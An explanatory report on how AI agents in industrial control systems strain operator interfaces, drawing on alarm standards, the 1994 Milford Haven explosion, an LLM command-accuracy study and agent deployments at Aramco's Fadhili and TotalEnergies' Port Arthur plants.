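# Human-machine interface problems introduced by AI agents in industrial automation and control systems

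## How operators run a plant, and what an AI agent adds

Industrial automation and control systems are the sensors, computers, networks and valves that keep a refinery, chemical plant or power station running within set limits. Operators supervise these systems from a control room. They see the process and act on it through displays, alarms and controls, which together make up the human-machine interface (HMI). Engineers have recently begun to add AI agents, which are software that uses a learned model to interpret a situation and choose an action. The agent then either proposes the action to the operator or carries it out itself. The operator now has to understand the agent as well as the process, without the decades of practice and documentation that support the use of an ordinary control room.

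### Holding one level

Take a single vessel, the reflux drum of a distillation column. Vapour leaves the top of the column, a condenser turns it into liquid, and the liquid collects in the drum. One pump returns part of it to the column (the reflux) and another sends the rest away as product (the distillate). Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, their simulated plant for testing AI agents, write the drum's liquid balance as

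$$\frac{dM}{dt} = F_{\text{cond}} - (R + D + F_{\text{leak}})$$

where *M* is the liquid in the drum, *F*<sub>cond</sub> the rate at which condensed vapour arrives, *R* the reflux, *D* the distillate and *F*<sub>leak</sub> any leak. In normal running *R* is 80.0 kmol/h and *D* is 73.2 kmol/h, so the level stands still only if the condenser delivers 153.2 kmol/h.

A control loop does the holding. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares the measurement with the value that the operator has asked for (the setpoint), and a valve, let us say on the distillate line, opens or closes in response. The usual controller for this job is proportional-integral:

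$$u = u_0 + K_c\left(e + \frac{1}{\tau}\int e\,dt\right)$$

Here *u* is the valve opening, *u*<sub>0</sub> is its starting value, and the error *e* is the height of the level above its setpoint. The first term in the bracket responds to the current error, and the integral responds to how long the error has lasted. Two tuning numbers, *K<sub>c</sub>* and *τ*, determine how the controller behaves, and an engineer can write both on a data sheet.

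Now suppose a cooling problem halves the condensation, to 76.6 kmol/h. The drum level falls and the controller closes the distillate valve. Even with the valve fully shut, the drum loses 3.4 kmol/h because the reflux alone takes 80 kmol/h, so the controller cannot stop the level from falling. Meanwhile, the uncondensed vapour raises the pressure in the column.

A plant has many such loops, and a distributed control system (DCS) connects them. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes controllers spread around the site, each running one part of the process, and a supervisory computer that sends them setpoints and collects their data. Dividing control this way limits the damage that any one fault can do. At the HMI, the operator reads current values and past trends and changes setpoints. The operator can also put a loop into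 manual and move the valve directly.

An alarm signals that a measurement has crossed a limit and needs a response. The safety instrumented system (SIS) is independent of the DCS, and its only task is to trip the plant when a measurement reaches a dangerous limit, which means shutting equipment down into a safe state. In the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, a loss of condensing capacity can raise the column pressure enough to cause a trip. That small plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 separate safety functions.

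### Normal running, upset, emergency

The control loops need little intervention within the range of conditions engineers tuned them for. The operator watches trends, changes setpoints when the production plan changes, prepares equipment for maintenance, and tries to notice slow drift before it triggers an alarm.

An upset is a different job because operators have to work out the cause before they can choose a remedy. In the drum example, a low-level alarm and a high-pressure alarm arrive close together. A leak would explain the level but not the pressure. Lost cooling water or a fouled condenser would explain both. There could also be a faulty pressure sensor and an unrelated level problem. Depending on the cause, the remedy may be to start a standby pump, cut the feed, or reduce the steam that boils the column. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM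 Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists what operators consult in such a case: alarms, procedures, piping and instrumentation diagrams, interlocks (automatic rules that block or force an action) and process trends. They may have too much to consult. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on agents for fault recovery, points to alarm floods, in which many alarms in quick succession overwhelm operators.

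The operator tries to diagnose and correct a fault before the SIS acts, and orders a shutdown only when no correction will work. Stopping the plant is expensive and adds its own hazard. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) notes that process-safety incidents concentrate in startups and shutdowns.

In an emergency, the operator has fewer choices. The safety instrumented system has tripped the plant or is about to, and the operator checks that the valves have moved, follows the emergency procedure and takes over whatever the automation is no longer handling. NIST recommends designing systems to step down from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with operators more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation.

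Some processes move too fast for an operator to intervene in an emergency. Gary Rathwell, a control engineer with more than 40 years' experience, describes one in the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*. Around 1980, engineers put a high-pressure polyethylene reactor under model-based digital control. If that control failed, no operator could adjust the pressure fast enough to prevent a release, and such releases had been known to break windows a mile away. An emergency stop would probably have destroyed the compressor house and killed everyone inside. The engineers therefore built automatic sequences that recognised the state of the plant and then ramped down, held or resumed circulation. They could hand some emergencies to machines, well before anyone spoke of AI agents in plants, because they had worked out every sequence beforehand.

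### Where an agent sits

Engineers sort plant equipment by the numbered levels of the Purdue model. Sensors and valves are at level 0, controllers at level 1, the operator's displays at level 2, site-wide systems such as the data archive at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Higher levels work on longer timescales. PERA's page on architecture levels gives the example of a water-flow sensor. The level 1 controller uses the sensor's reading twice a second, the operator's display shows a sample every one to five seconds, an optimiser at level 3 uses one-minute averages, and maintenance planners at level 5 work from monthly totals.

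CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, surveyed AI uses by level in joint guidance with seven other agencies. They place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer requests in ordinary language, mostly at levels 4 and 5. An LLM agent that changes setpoints is doing the operator's work, which is level 2, whatever machine it runs on. According to a rule in PERA's training slides on the levels, data that move up a level take on the speed and reliability of the higher level, even if they later flow back down. By that rule, a setpoint sent to the drum by an agent on an office server is subject to the office network's delays and outages.

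### Three kinds of agent

An agent's possible effect on a plant depends on its authority as well as its model. An advisory agent gives the operator information or recommendations but leaves every action to them. A closed-loop agent changes plant settings without approval of each action. Koelemij (2026) writes in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* that most industrial AI is still advisory. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) found that three quarters of the systems they surveyed were at the prototype or early validation stage.

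**An advisory assistant built on an LLM** runs alongside the operator's usual displays. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes one on an experimental rig for nuclear engineering. The operator types a question into a web dashboard, such as whether it is safe to raise reactor power. Ordinary software then fetches live measurements over OPC-UA, a standard protocol for industrial data, calculates derived quantities, and adds both to the question as text. The LLM receives this text, and its answer appears on the dashboard but does not control any equipment.

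An AI's bad advice can still affect the plant if a person acts on it. The Chemical Engineer's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* describes a case in which an AI suggested replacing a thermocouple, a temperature sensor, when the real fault was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the valve still sticking, and a furnace fire followed.

**A controller trained by reinforcement learning** has no conversation with anybody. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The controller, typically a neural network, tries an action; a formula that the engineers have written scores the result (the reward); and the training procedure adjusts the network so as to raise the expected total

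$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, a number a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. For the drum, the formula might deduct points for distance from the level setpoint and for steam consumed. The trained network takes in measurements as numbers at a fixed interval, much as a proportional-integral controller does, though often many more of them. It puts out a number as well, a setpoint or a valve position, which the control system applies directly when the network runs in closed loop. On the HMI the operator sees the valve move. Unless someone has built a separate display for the purpose, no reason comes with the movement, and in place of two tuning numbers there are thousands of weights that mean nothing one by one. Such methods still need extensive training, simulation and validation before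 deployment, according to *From Detection to Action*.

**An LLM agent that can call plant software** produces text too, but some of that text is commands in a fixed format that other programs execute. Alhazmi, who works at the Saudi chemicals company SABIC, built one for the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant. An alarm or a periodic timer starts it. Software first converts the raw measurements into a summary of how far each variable is from its limit, how soon it will reach that limit at the present rate, and the direction of the trends. The model may test an action on a simulator. It then returns one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action from a short menu, such as a setpoint change within limits, a prepared procedure or an orderly shutdown.

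The menu has no entry for moving a valve. An accepted setpoint goes to the ordinary controller, which moves the valve. In the decision that Alhazmi describes in full, the alarm came 2.9 hours into the run and the action took effect three minutes later. An early version of the summary gave the margin to every safety limit but showed product targets only as setpoints beside their measurements. Once the summary also reported the deviation from target, the agent followed the commanded change of product grade in all three scenarios that tested this.

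The same LLM can serve as an adviser or as a closed-loop agent, depending on whether its command goes to a screen for approval or straight to the control system.

### Four properties that nobody may know

In PERA's undated article *Risks of AI Interfaces in Process Plants*, Rathwell writes that operators' interfaces to control systems and equipment evolved over many years and are thoroughly documented in the plant design. An agent adds new interfaces, and he warns that their reliability, response, resolution and repairability "may not be known and may even be unpredictable". He grants that an agent may be faster and better than a person, for example at detecting and dealing with an intruder on the plant network before any human could. But if the operator does not understand what is happening, he argues, the result is confusion, and the operator is no longer in control.

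He ties this to what he calls the line of automation, the boundary between what people do and what machines do. Engineers choose that boundary when they design a plant, and an agent can shift it years after startup.

This is Rathwell's judgement as an experienced engineer, and he offers no measurements to support it. Part of the problem is also older than he suggests. In *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, he recalls expert systems of the 1990s, programs built from the best operators' rules, which ran a urea reactor in ways its operators often did not understand. Alarms, procedure books and a watchful lead operator dealt with that. Speed is one thing that has changed. In PERA's *Plant AI and Human Interfaces*, he says that an agent exchanges millions of bits per second with a control system, while an operator at a screen and keyboard manages only a few. Wheatley (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence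 and Human Abnormal Situation Management*, adds that once AI is part of the control system, people will find it harder to tell changes in the process from the AI's own interventions. A falling level in the drum, for example, may mean that there is a leak or that an agent has just raised the reflux.

Rathwell's article lists the four properties without defining them, but other PERA documents define them for devices and networks. The device measures and typical values below come from PERA's network design principles. The last column adapts them to agents and is only a working definition.

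| Property | Measure for a device | Typical value | Working definition for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Mean time between failures | Months to years | The probability that the agent does what the plant requires, under stated conditions, when the need arises |
| Response | Time to get the answer | Milliseconds to seconds | How quickly the agent answers or acts, and how much that time varies |
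| Resolution | Time between samples | Milliseconds to seconds | How fine the detail is that the interface shows the operator or accepts from them |
| Repairability | Time to repair a device or switch to a backup | Seconds to hours | How readily people can find a fault, correct it and show that the correction worked |

The adaptation is necessary because the measures used for devices assume that a failure is visible, as when a dead transmitter stops sending. An LLM agent can respond promptly all year, with no failure that a maintenance log would record, and still give a wrong answer at a critical moment. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. A technician can swap a circuit board while the plant runs, but repairing a model can mean installing a new version, which may behave differently in situations unrelated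 to the fault. Newer PERA pages replace repairability with "resilience", which also covers recovery from human error and cyber-attack. One of them, *What are 4Rs*, suggests using the four properties to assess the risks of AI models but gives no values for any model.

Engineers disagree about how much to let an agent do while these values are uncertain. Some would let agents act on the plant wherever they outperform people. Others would keep the operator in charge of every consequential action. A third group would let agents act, but only through fixed checks that ordinary software enforces. The dispute is over four questions: whether anyone can know how reliable an agent is before the plant depends on it, whether the process leaves enough time for the agent to answer and the operator to check, whether staff can diagnose a faulty agent, replace it and return it to service, and whether operators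 still understand the plant well enough to take over.

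## How an agent's interface differs from a documented operator interface

Rathwell contrasts AI agents with operator interfaces that engineers have documented thoroughly. In such an interface, someone has decided in advance what each alarm is for, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it, and has written this down where the next shift can find it. Each value on a display has a fixed place, and each colour has a fixed meaning. Plants had screens and alarms long before they had such rules, and accidents did much to show that the rules were needed.

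### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at and around the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. By the end of the morning, the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was the only unit still running at the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company. The cracking unit exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

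*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the sequence. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and into the flare line. The flare system could not handle that much liquid, and a pipe failed at the outlet of its knock-out drum, which catches stray liquid. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded.

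HSE lists two faults in the HMI: the control panel graphics gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A display of the vessel's inflow and outflow beside its level could have shown the operators that liquid was entering and none was leaving, regardless of the valve indicator, although it would not have freed the valve.

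The lessons that the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws from the accident resemble current alarm practice. It says engineers should document the operator response each alarm requires and keep the number of alarms to what one person can monitor effectively. It also calls for a formal hazard analysis of every plant modification, including those made in an emergency. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published the first edition of its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, two years after HSE's full report. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 followed.

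### What an alarm record contains

These documents describe alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews each alarm and decides whether it should exist. For each alarm it keeps, the team records the likely cause, the consequence if nobody acts, the action the operator should take, and the available response time, which is the time after the alarm during which action can still prevent the consequence.

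The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), a companion to EEMUA 191, explains how to review the most important alarms. An experienced operator, an alarm engineer and a process safety specialist follow each alarm through five stages: the operator notices it, keeps it in mind until accepting it, works out the cause, plans a response and carries it out. An alarm can fail at any stage, for instance by sounding like twenty others or giving no clue to its cause.

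The position of the alarm limit matters as much as the text. If the limit is too close to normal running, the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong and operators learn to ignore it, but if it is too close to the danger point, they have no time to act. Operators should not be able to move the limit to suit themselves. The team also assigns each alarm a priority. One method in EEMUA 191 multiplies a score for the hazard by a score for the time until the consequence occurs. The target is to give only 5% of alarms high priority, since an operator with fifty urgent alarms cannot choose between them.

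According to the Energy Institute's benchmarks, taken from EEMUA 191, an average total load of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood. At more than 100 in ten minutes, the operator will probably abandon the alarm system.

The main standard for displays is ISA-101, which arranges them in four levels: an overview of the whole system, a display for each unit, detailed displays for particular tasks, and diagnostic displays for troubleshooting. The operator watches the overview and moves down a level when something needs attention. Under related guidance, the graphics are mostly grey so that a red mark stands out. An operator who has used such a display for years knows where to look without reading the text.

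### One drum, two messages

Take the reflux drum again, this time with the level rising. Suppose the distillate pump stops. Condensed vapour still arrives at 153.2 kmol/h and the reflux still takes 80, so the drum gains 73.2 kmol/h, or 1.22 kmol a minute. If the full drum holds 61 kmol, the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute. The high-level alarm sounds at 80%, which leaves

$$t = \frac{100 - 80}{2} = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

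before the drum overflows. The team that rationalised this alarm might have written the following record:

- **Alarm:** reflux drum level high, 80%, high priority.
- **Likely causes:** distillate pump stopped; distillate valve stuck shut; level controller left in manual.
- **Consequence:** liquid overflows into the flare line.
- **Operator action:** start the standby distillate pump. If the level is still rising, cut the feed to the column.
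- **Available response time:** 10 minutes.

Setting the alarm at 80% leaves time to find the cause without too many unnecessary alarms. An alarm at 95% would leave two and a half minutes, which is hardly enough, while one at 60% would leave 20 minutes but might sound every week in normal operation.

Suppose that an advisory agent built on an LLM monitors the same drum and sends this message: "The reflux drum is filling quickly, probably because the distillate pump has stopped. Consider starting the standby pump. There should be time to do this before the drum overflows." Every sentence is correct, and the message also picks the most likely of the three causes, which the record cannot do.

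| | Documented alarm | Agent's message |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed meaning | The level has passed 80% | "Filling quickly" has no agreed threshold |
| Repeatability | The same condition brings up the same alarm and the same record | The wording, and perhaps the advice, may differ next time |
| Resolution | A level in percent and a time in minutes | "Quickly" and "time to do this" |
| Stated limits | One drum, one alarm limit, a response time based on 2 points a minute | None, unless engineers require them |
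| Place on the screen | A fixed alarm list and a mark beside the drum | A text panel where newer messages push older ones away |
| What the operator can check | The level, the pump and the written record | The level and the pump, but not how the agent connected them |

Engineers can close some of these gaps by requiring the agent to fill in a form with the level, the rate of rise and the minutes remaining, and by giving that form a permanent place on the screen. This would restore most of the resolution. Repeatability is harder to restore because many LLMs are designed to vary their output. How much that variation matters depends on how it affects reliability.

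The agent's message is hard to check completely. The operator can confirm within seconds that the pump has stopped, but the message does not mention the level controller, so the operator cannot tell whether the agent ruled out a controller left in manual or never considered it. With the record, an operator can at least check each listed cause.

The record can also be wrong, because its ten minutes depend on a rate assumed in advance. If the level rises by 4 points a minute, the drum overflows in five minutes, but the record still gives ten. An agent that divides the remaining space by the current rate will get the correct time, but so will one line of ordinary code, which needs no LLM and gives the same answer every time.

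It is also unclear whether the agent's message is an alarm or an alert. The Energy Institute follows EEMUA 191 in separating the two. An alarm needs a defined response, which the operator should make immediately unless a more urgent alarm is waiting. An alert gives information, such as that a vessel has reached its target temperature, and ignoring it should never put a demand on a safety system unless an alarm has sounded first. The system should suppress alerts in abnormal situations to keep the screen clear.

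An agent's message doesn't fit well as either an alert or an alarm. If the plant treats it as an alert, the system should suppress it during an upset, which is when the operator most needs help with diagnosis. If the plant treats it as an alarm, it adds to the alarm load, and someone has to define the operator's response before the agent has written the message. The plant can instead keep the ordinary alarm and let the agent comment on it. An operator who ignores the comment then still gets the alarm, as long as nobody removes that alarm later.

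### Giving commands in ordinary language

On an ordinary HMI, the operator enters a command by selecting one loop and typing a number into its setpoint field, where the variable, unit and limits are already set. When the operator speaks or types the command as a sentence, software has to work out all three.

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, proposed supplementing or replacing touch panels with such sentences. Their system uses OPC UA, the data protocol that also feeds the testbed assistant described earlier. A server on the machine's controller publishes each variable as a node with a unique identifier and a data type. Any client program with the right credentials can read the node, watch it or write a new value to it, regardless of who made the controller.

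The LLM acts on the controller through three tools, which are short Python functions. One reads a value, another overwrites it, and the third adjusts it by an amount or a percentage. The LLM's instructions contain a dictionary of the available nodes and the connection details for each machine. When an operator types "Reduce the temperature by 10 %", the model should select the adjusting tool and supply the node, the number and the direction. The function then calculates the new value, connects to the server, writes the value and returns the outcome to the model, which either calls another tool or composes a reply. Because the function does the arithmetic, the model cannot miscalculate the new value, but it can still choose the wrong tool or supply the wrong inputs.

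Hofmann and colleagues tested five models on a Siemens controller with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. They had an LLM generate 50 typed commands, which they then reviewed. Fifteen commands changed one variable, fifteen changed two, ten changed three and ten changed all four. A command counted as correct only if every variable in it ended up with the right value. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each got 48 right, and GPT-5 mini got 49. gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32b, which the team ran on its own hardware, got 45 each.

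That makes 15 failures in 250 attempts. They contained 16 errors, because GPT-5 made two in the same command.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign, usually a lost minus | 9 | Told to reduce the speed by 10, the model raised it by 10 |
| Tool run twice | 3 | Told to increase the speed by 20, the model raised it by 40 |
| Verb misread | 2 | Told to "drop" the speed 5, the model set it to 5 |
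| Wrong tool | 1 | Told to adjust the speed to 30, the model raised it by 30 |
| Request for confirmation | 1 | The model asked whether it had understood |

Accuracy was 90 to 98%, but the kind of error matters more to an operator than the percentage. The most common error moved the variable by the right amount in the wrong direction, whereas a person who mistypes a setpoint may be wrong by any amount. For example, if an operator sees the drum filling and asks for a level setpoint 10 points lower, but the minus sign is lost, the controller starts closing the distillate valve to raise the level.

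In the last row of the table, Hofmann and colleagues counted a question back to the user as an error because the model had not carried out the command. GPT-5 mini asked the question at command 48, which three of the other four models got wrong, two through sign errors and one by misreading the verb. In a control room, asking would have been better than any of those three responses. If the scoring had accepted the question, GPT-5 mini would have had no errors.

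The results also suggest that an interface would be more reliable if it used absolute values instead of relative changes. A lost sign reverses a relative change, and a repeated call doubles it. When Qwen3:32b wrote the same word to a text field twice, however, nothing went wrong. An interface could therefore turn "reduce by 10" into "speed: 60 now, 50 after the change" and wait for the operator to approve the two numbers. Hofmann and colleagues note that human approval can be added. Percentages could still be ambiguous, since plants measure many levels in percent. Raising a level setpoint of 50% "by 10%" could mean 60% or 55%, and only the person who gave the command knows which.

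The team then tried the approach on a real machine, on which a robot sprays a protective coating onto bundles of cable. Here people spoke their commands, mostly in German. One model transcribed the speech, a small LLM chose the function calls and composed an answer, and another model read the answer aloud. When asked to start the process at 20% higher speed, the system replied that it had raised the speed by 20% and started. The dictionary included minimum and maximum values for each setting, and a separate variable triggered whole sequences such as wiping the nozzle. The team reports no accuracy for this machine, so the figures of 90 to 98% apply only to typed commands on a bench. The team also did not time operators doing the same jobs at a touch panel. The study shows that the method can work, but not whether it is faster or safer than the panel it might replace.

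### Displays that change with the situation

An agent might also decide what appears on the screen. *When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Gothenburg, examines how generative AI could adapt the HMIs of safety-critical plants. Öberg derived six design principles from interviews with eight people and a literature review, then drew static mock-ups for an oil and water separator. The abstract describes all eight participants as operators, but the participant list contains one operator and one operator leader, both from pulp and paper, alongside designers, managers and an AI specialist. Nobody from an oil and gas control room took part, although oil and gas is the thesis's main example.

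The first principle is spatial stability. The display may change only inside regions the designers have set aside. In the mock-ups, the AI's suggestions stay in one panel while the process graphic keeps its layout. The two people who do the work explained why. The operator had learned where everything was and expected a changed overview to slow the search for a fault. The operator leader compared a display that rearranges itself to someone moving the folders on your desktop.

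Another principle is that operators must be able to see why the system highlights or suggests something, and must always be able to override or ignore it. Öberg also wants the interface to adapt less as time runs short. One interviewee, the AI specialist, described a "danger zone" in which the operator has to track changes in both the display and the process. For the drum, this would mean that an agent may rearrange its own panel when the process is quiet, but should not change the display in the ten minutes after the alarm.

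The remaining principles, which are closer to ordinary HMI practice, are to reserve colour for abnormal states, attach context to alarms, and bring together information that now sits in separate logs. Öberg suggests having the LLM base its explanations on passages retrieved from approved procedures and past reports, so that the operator could trace a recommendation to its source. This would only partly help with the last row of the drum comparison, because a genuine procedure may still be the wrong one for the current fault.

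The evidence that these principles work is thin. Six designers met online for an hour, read three of the six principles and had ten minutes to sketch a display. They found the principles clear, and four of the designers chose the one about alarms, which is nearest to what they already do. The three did not include the principles on operator authority and time pressure, so the two that matter most in an emergency have not been tested. No operator used a working display, so the thesis does not show whether an adapting display helps anyone find a fault sooner. Öberg acknowledges most of these limits and treats the workshop as a first indication. The argument for spatial stability is still persuasive, because it is consistent with long-standing HMI practice and with what the two people closest to the work said.

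### Documented interfaces fail too

A defender of agents can fairly object that this comparison makes the old interface look better than it was. The operators at Milford Haven had alarms and screens, but the alarms came too fast to use. Documentation would have helped only up to a point, because engineers write each alarm record for a fault that arrives on its own. In a flood of 100 alarms in ten minutes, an operator has six seconds for each alarm and no time to open its record, however good the record is.

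The Energy Institute acknowledges in its guidance that older control systems can make it hard to remove even an alarm that everyone agrees is a nuisance. It suggests that plants with these systems may have to train operators to recognise patterns of alarms instead of answering each one. Experienced operators already do this, but newer ones are slower at it. Öberg's interviewees said that engineers add to screens but seldom clear them out, and that nobody noticed some deviations until the next shift arrived with fresh eyes.

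Learned models may be good at recognising patterns across many signals. An agent could report that 40 of the 100 alarms have one cause, a stopped cooling pump, and put that at the top of the list. Öberg's interviewees were more positive about this than about anything else. The operator who disliked moving layouts wanted a fixed alarm screen that showed possible actions and what had worked last time. Others hoped for earlier warnings and help finding root causes. The thesis reports no measured effects.

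At Milford Haven, an agent that relied on the valve indicator would have repeated the error on the screen. To catch the error, it would have had to notice that the vessel kept filling even though the indicator showed its outlet valve open. Ordinary software can make the same comparison if an engineer has thought of it beforehand. An agent would be more useful when faults combine in a way no engineer anticipated, but then nobody has a written answer to check it against.

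Summaries also lose detail. If a sentence explains 40 of 100 alarms, the operator may think it explains all of them. The 1994 storm disturbed several units at once, so a single explanation would have been wrong. The Energy Institute warns that people look for evidence to support their first diagnosis and overlook evidence that conflicts with it. An agent that supplies the first diagnosis could make this worse unless the operator can still see the unexplained alarms.

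The strongest practical reason to keep the old alarms comes from an example in the same guide, in which an organisation removed or downgraded some alarms on the advice of experienced operators. A later safety assessment found that several of them counted as layers of protection, and the organisation had to restore them. A plant that retired alarms because an agent now summarises them could make the same mistake. To justify the change, its engineers would have to show that the agent can be relied on to warn the operator at least as well as the alarms did.

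## The case for letting agents act on the plant

Some suppliers and plant owners want agents to do more than comment on alarms. They say the operator is often the most overstretched part of a control room, and they expect an agent to notice trouble earlier than a person would and to respond the same way on every shift. They also say plant staff can learn how far to trust an agent by giving it authority gradually. A gas plant in Saudi Arabia already uses closed-loop agents to run one of its units, and a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi has tried such an agent on live production.

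### Too few experienced operators

Honeywell, which sells distributed control systems, has made this case at length. Colin Hams, one of its product managers, told the company's users' conference in June 2026 that about 40% of the industrial workforce will probably retire within ten years. He added that performance already varies by 10 to 25% between shifts because some operators have far more experience than others. Control's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), sponsored coverage in a trade magazine, repeats his figures without naming the studies behind them.

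Hams also cited the limits of operators' attention. An operator can supervise hundreds of variables during steady operation, but can actively follow only three to five during a startup or an upset. Meanwhile, manual interventions can rise from a few an hour to hundreds, and at 200 an hour the operator has 18 seconds for each.

Advice does little for an operator in that position, because reading and approving a recommendation takes up attention that is already short. If the veterans have retired, the advice also goes to someone less able to judge it. The staffing problem therefore becomes an argument for closed-loop agents, which would deal with the disturbances they handle well so that the operator can concentrate on the rest.

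Honeywell (2026) claims that delegating such work to agents helps less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to that of a "seasoned veteran". Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) reports a more specific aim of giving staff with two years of experience the insight of people with twenty. Neither supports its statement with a test comparing novices with veterans.

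Human factors contribute to 40% of abnormal situations and unplanned shutdowns, according to Hams, and one outage can cost more than $2 million. These numbers help explain why plant owners are interested in agents. But the 40% figure doesn't account for the shutdowns that operators prevented, and an agent that takes over their work would have to prevent those too.

### Fadhili: agents in control of a gas-cleaning unit

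At the Fadhili gas plant, the Saudi oil company Aramco removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas by washing it with amine, a liquid solvent. Steam then heats the amine to drive off the captured gases so the plant can reuse it. Circulating more amine cleans the gas more thoroughly but takes more steam and pumping power.

Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese company that supplies the plant's control system, announced in October that several reinforcement-learning agents were controlling this unit directly. Its engineers had built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability. They then introduced the agents in three phases, section by section, until the agents controlled the core of the process. The agents work through the existing DCS so that the plant's safety functions still apply. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade account of the project,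 adds that the interlocks remained intact.

Yokogawa reports initial results in which amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15%, power use fell by about 5%, and the process ran more steadily with far fewer manual interventions, even as ambient conditions changed. The company says a detailed evaluation is still under way.

It does not explain where the savings come from, but process engineers know one likely mechanism. Suppose that the cleaned gas may contain at most 4 parts per million (ppm) of hydrogen sulphide, and that the content fluctuates with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.5 ppm. To stay within the limit nearly all the time, the operators might aim three standard deviations below it:

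$$\text{target} = \text{limit} - 3\sigma = 4 - 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5 \text{ ppm}$$

If an agent halves the fluctuation by making small corrections day and night, the target can rise to 3.25 ppm, and the unit needs less amine and steam to reach it. No operator could make those corrections by hand for a whole shift, so this is a fair example of the consistency proponents describe. The higher target also brings the unit closer to its limit, which leaves less room when a pump fails.

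Conventional advanced controllers save money in the same way. Yokogawa does not say what controlled the unit before, so the 10 to 15% could be an improvement over a well-tuned modern controller or over operators who had been making many of the adjustments themselves. It also does not say what period the comparison covers.

Yokogawa also does not say which measurements the agents read, which valves or setpoints they may change, or what the operator sees of their work. The only result that directly concerns operators is a fall in manual interventions, which the company does not quantify. Operators may be intervening less because the process needs less help, but they may also be hesitating to step in, and over the years they could lose the skill to do so.

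Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Engineer Live omits that qualification and describes the agents as robust enough for critical energy plants.

### Port Arthur: warnings, with the operator still acting

The agent at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, has much less authority. It serves the delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest residue of crude oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The pilot began in October 2024, according to Control's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026).

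Control's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024) describes Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant. Cesar Bravo of Honeywell explains there that the software searches the plant's historical data for patterns of alarms and for the operator actions that resolved them. A strip on the operator's console, called the runway, shows current events and those the software predicts for the next few hours. If an alarm sounds, the assistant shows what operators have typically done in similar cases and offers a choice of likely actions, which the operator can start with one click. Operators can also type questions in ordinary language.

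According to Honeywell's brochure *Experion Operations Assistant*, the console shows an analysis or recommended action only after an expert or senior operator has approved it. That makes the assistant more like a rationalised alarm record than the free-form message about the reflux drum. Like such a record, it has a gap for faults that nobody foresaw.

Honeywell (2025) reported preliminary results from the coking unit in November. The assistant had forecast five potential events, an average of 12 minutes before an alarm, and operators had used the time to correct the process. Honeywell did not say how many other warnings were false, or how many alarms came without a warning. The five forecasts are impressive only if false warnings were rare, because an assistant that issues hundreds of them is another source of nuisance alarms.

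Thomas Klein, who works on process control for TotalEnergies at Port Arthur, presented the pilot at the June 2026 conference, and Control sums up the verdict as a yes with "a few caveats and added tasks". Hams says that at Chevron, another pilot customer, guidance on alarms has shortened response times and made operators' handling more accurate and consistent, but Control's report of his talk includes no measurements.

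### Five minutes, or twelve?

Honeywell released the Operations Assistant commercially in spring 2026, and sources have since published several different warning times for it. *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (Automation World, 2026) gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilot phase. A summary in Control's *Honeywell Users Group* (2026), an index of mostly sponsored conference reports, gives 10 to 18 minutes. The latest figure comes from *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), an article that Honeywell supplied to an automation website.

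| Warning time | What it describes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes on average | Five potential events at Port Arthur | Honeywell, November 2025 |
| 5–10 minutes on average | The pilots taken together | Automation World, April 2026; Honeywell, June 2026 |
| 10–18 minutes | Dips in pressure | Control, June 2026 |
| Up to 10 minutes | Port Arthur | Ford, August 2026 |

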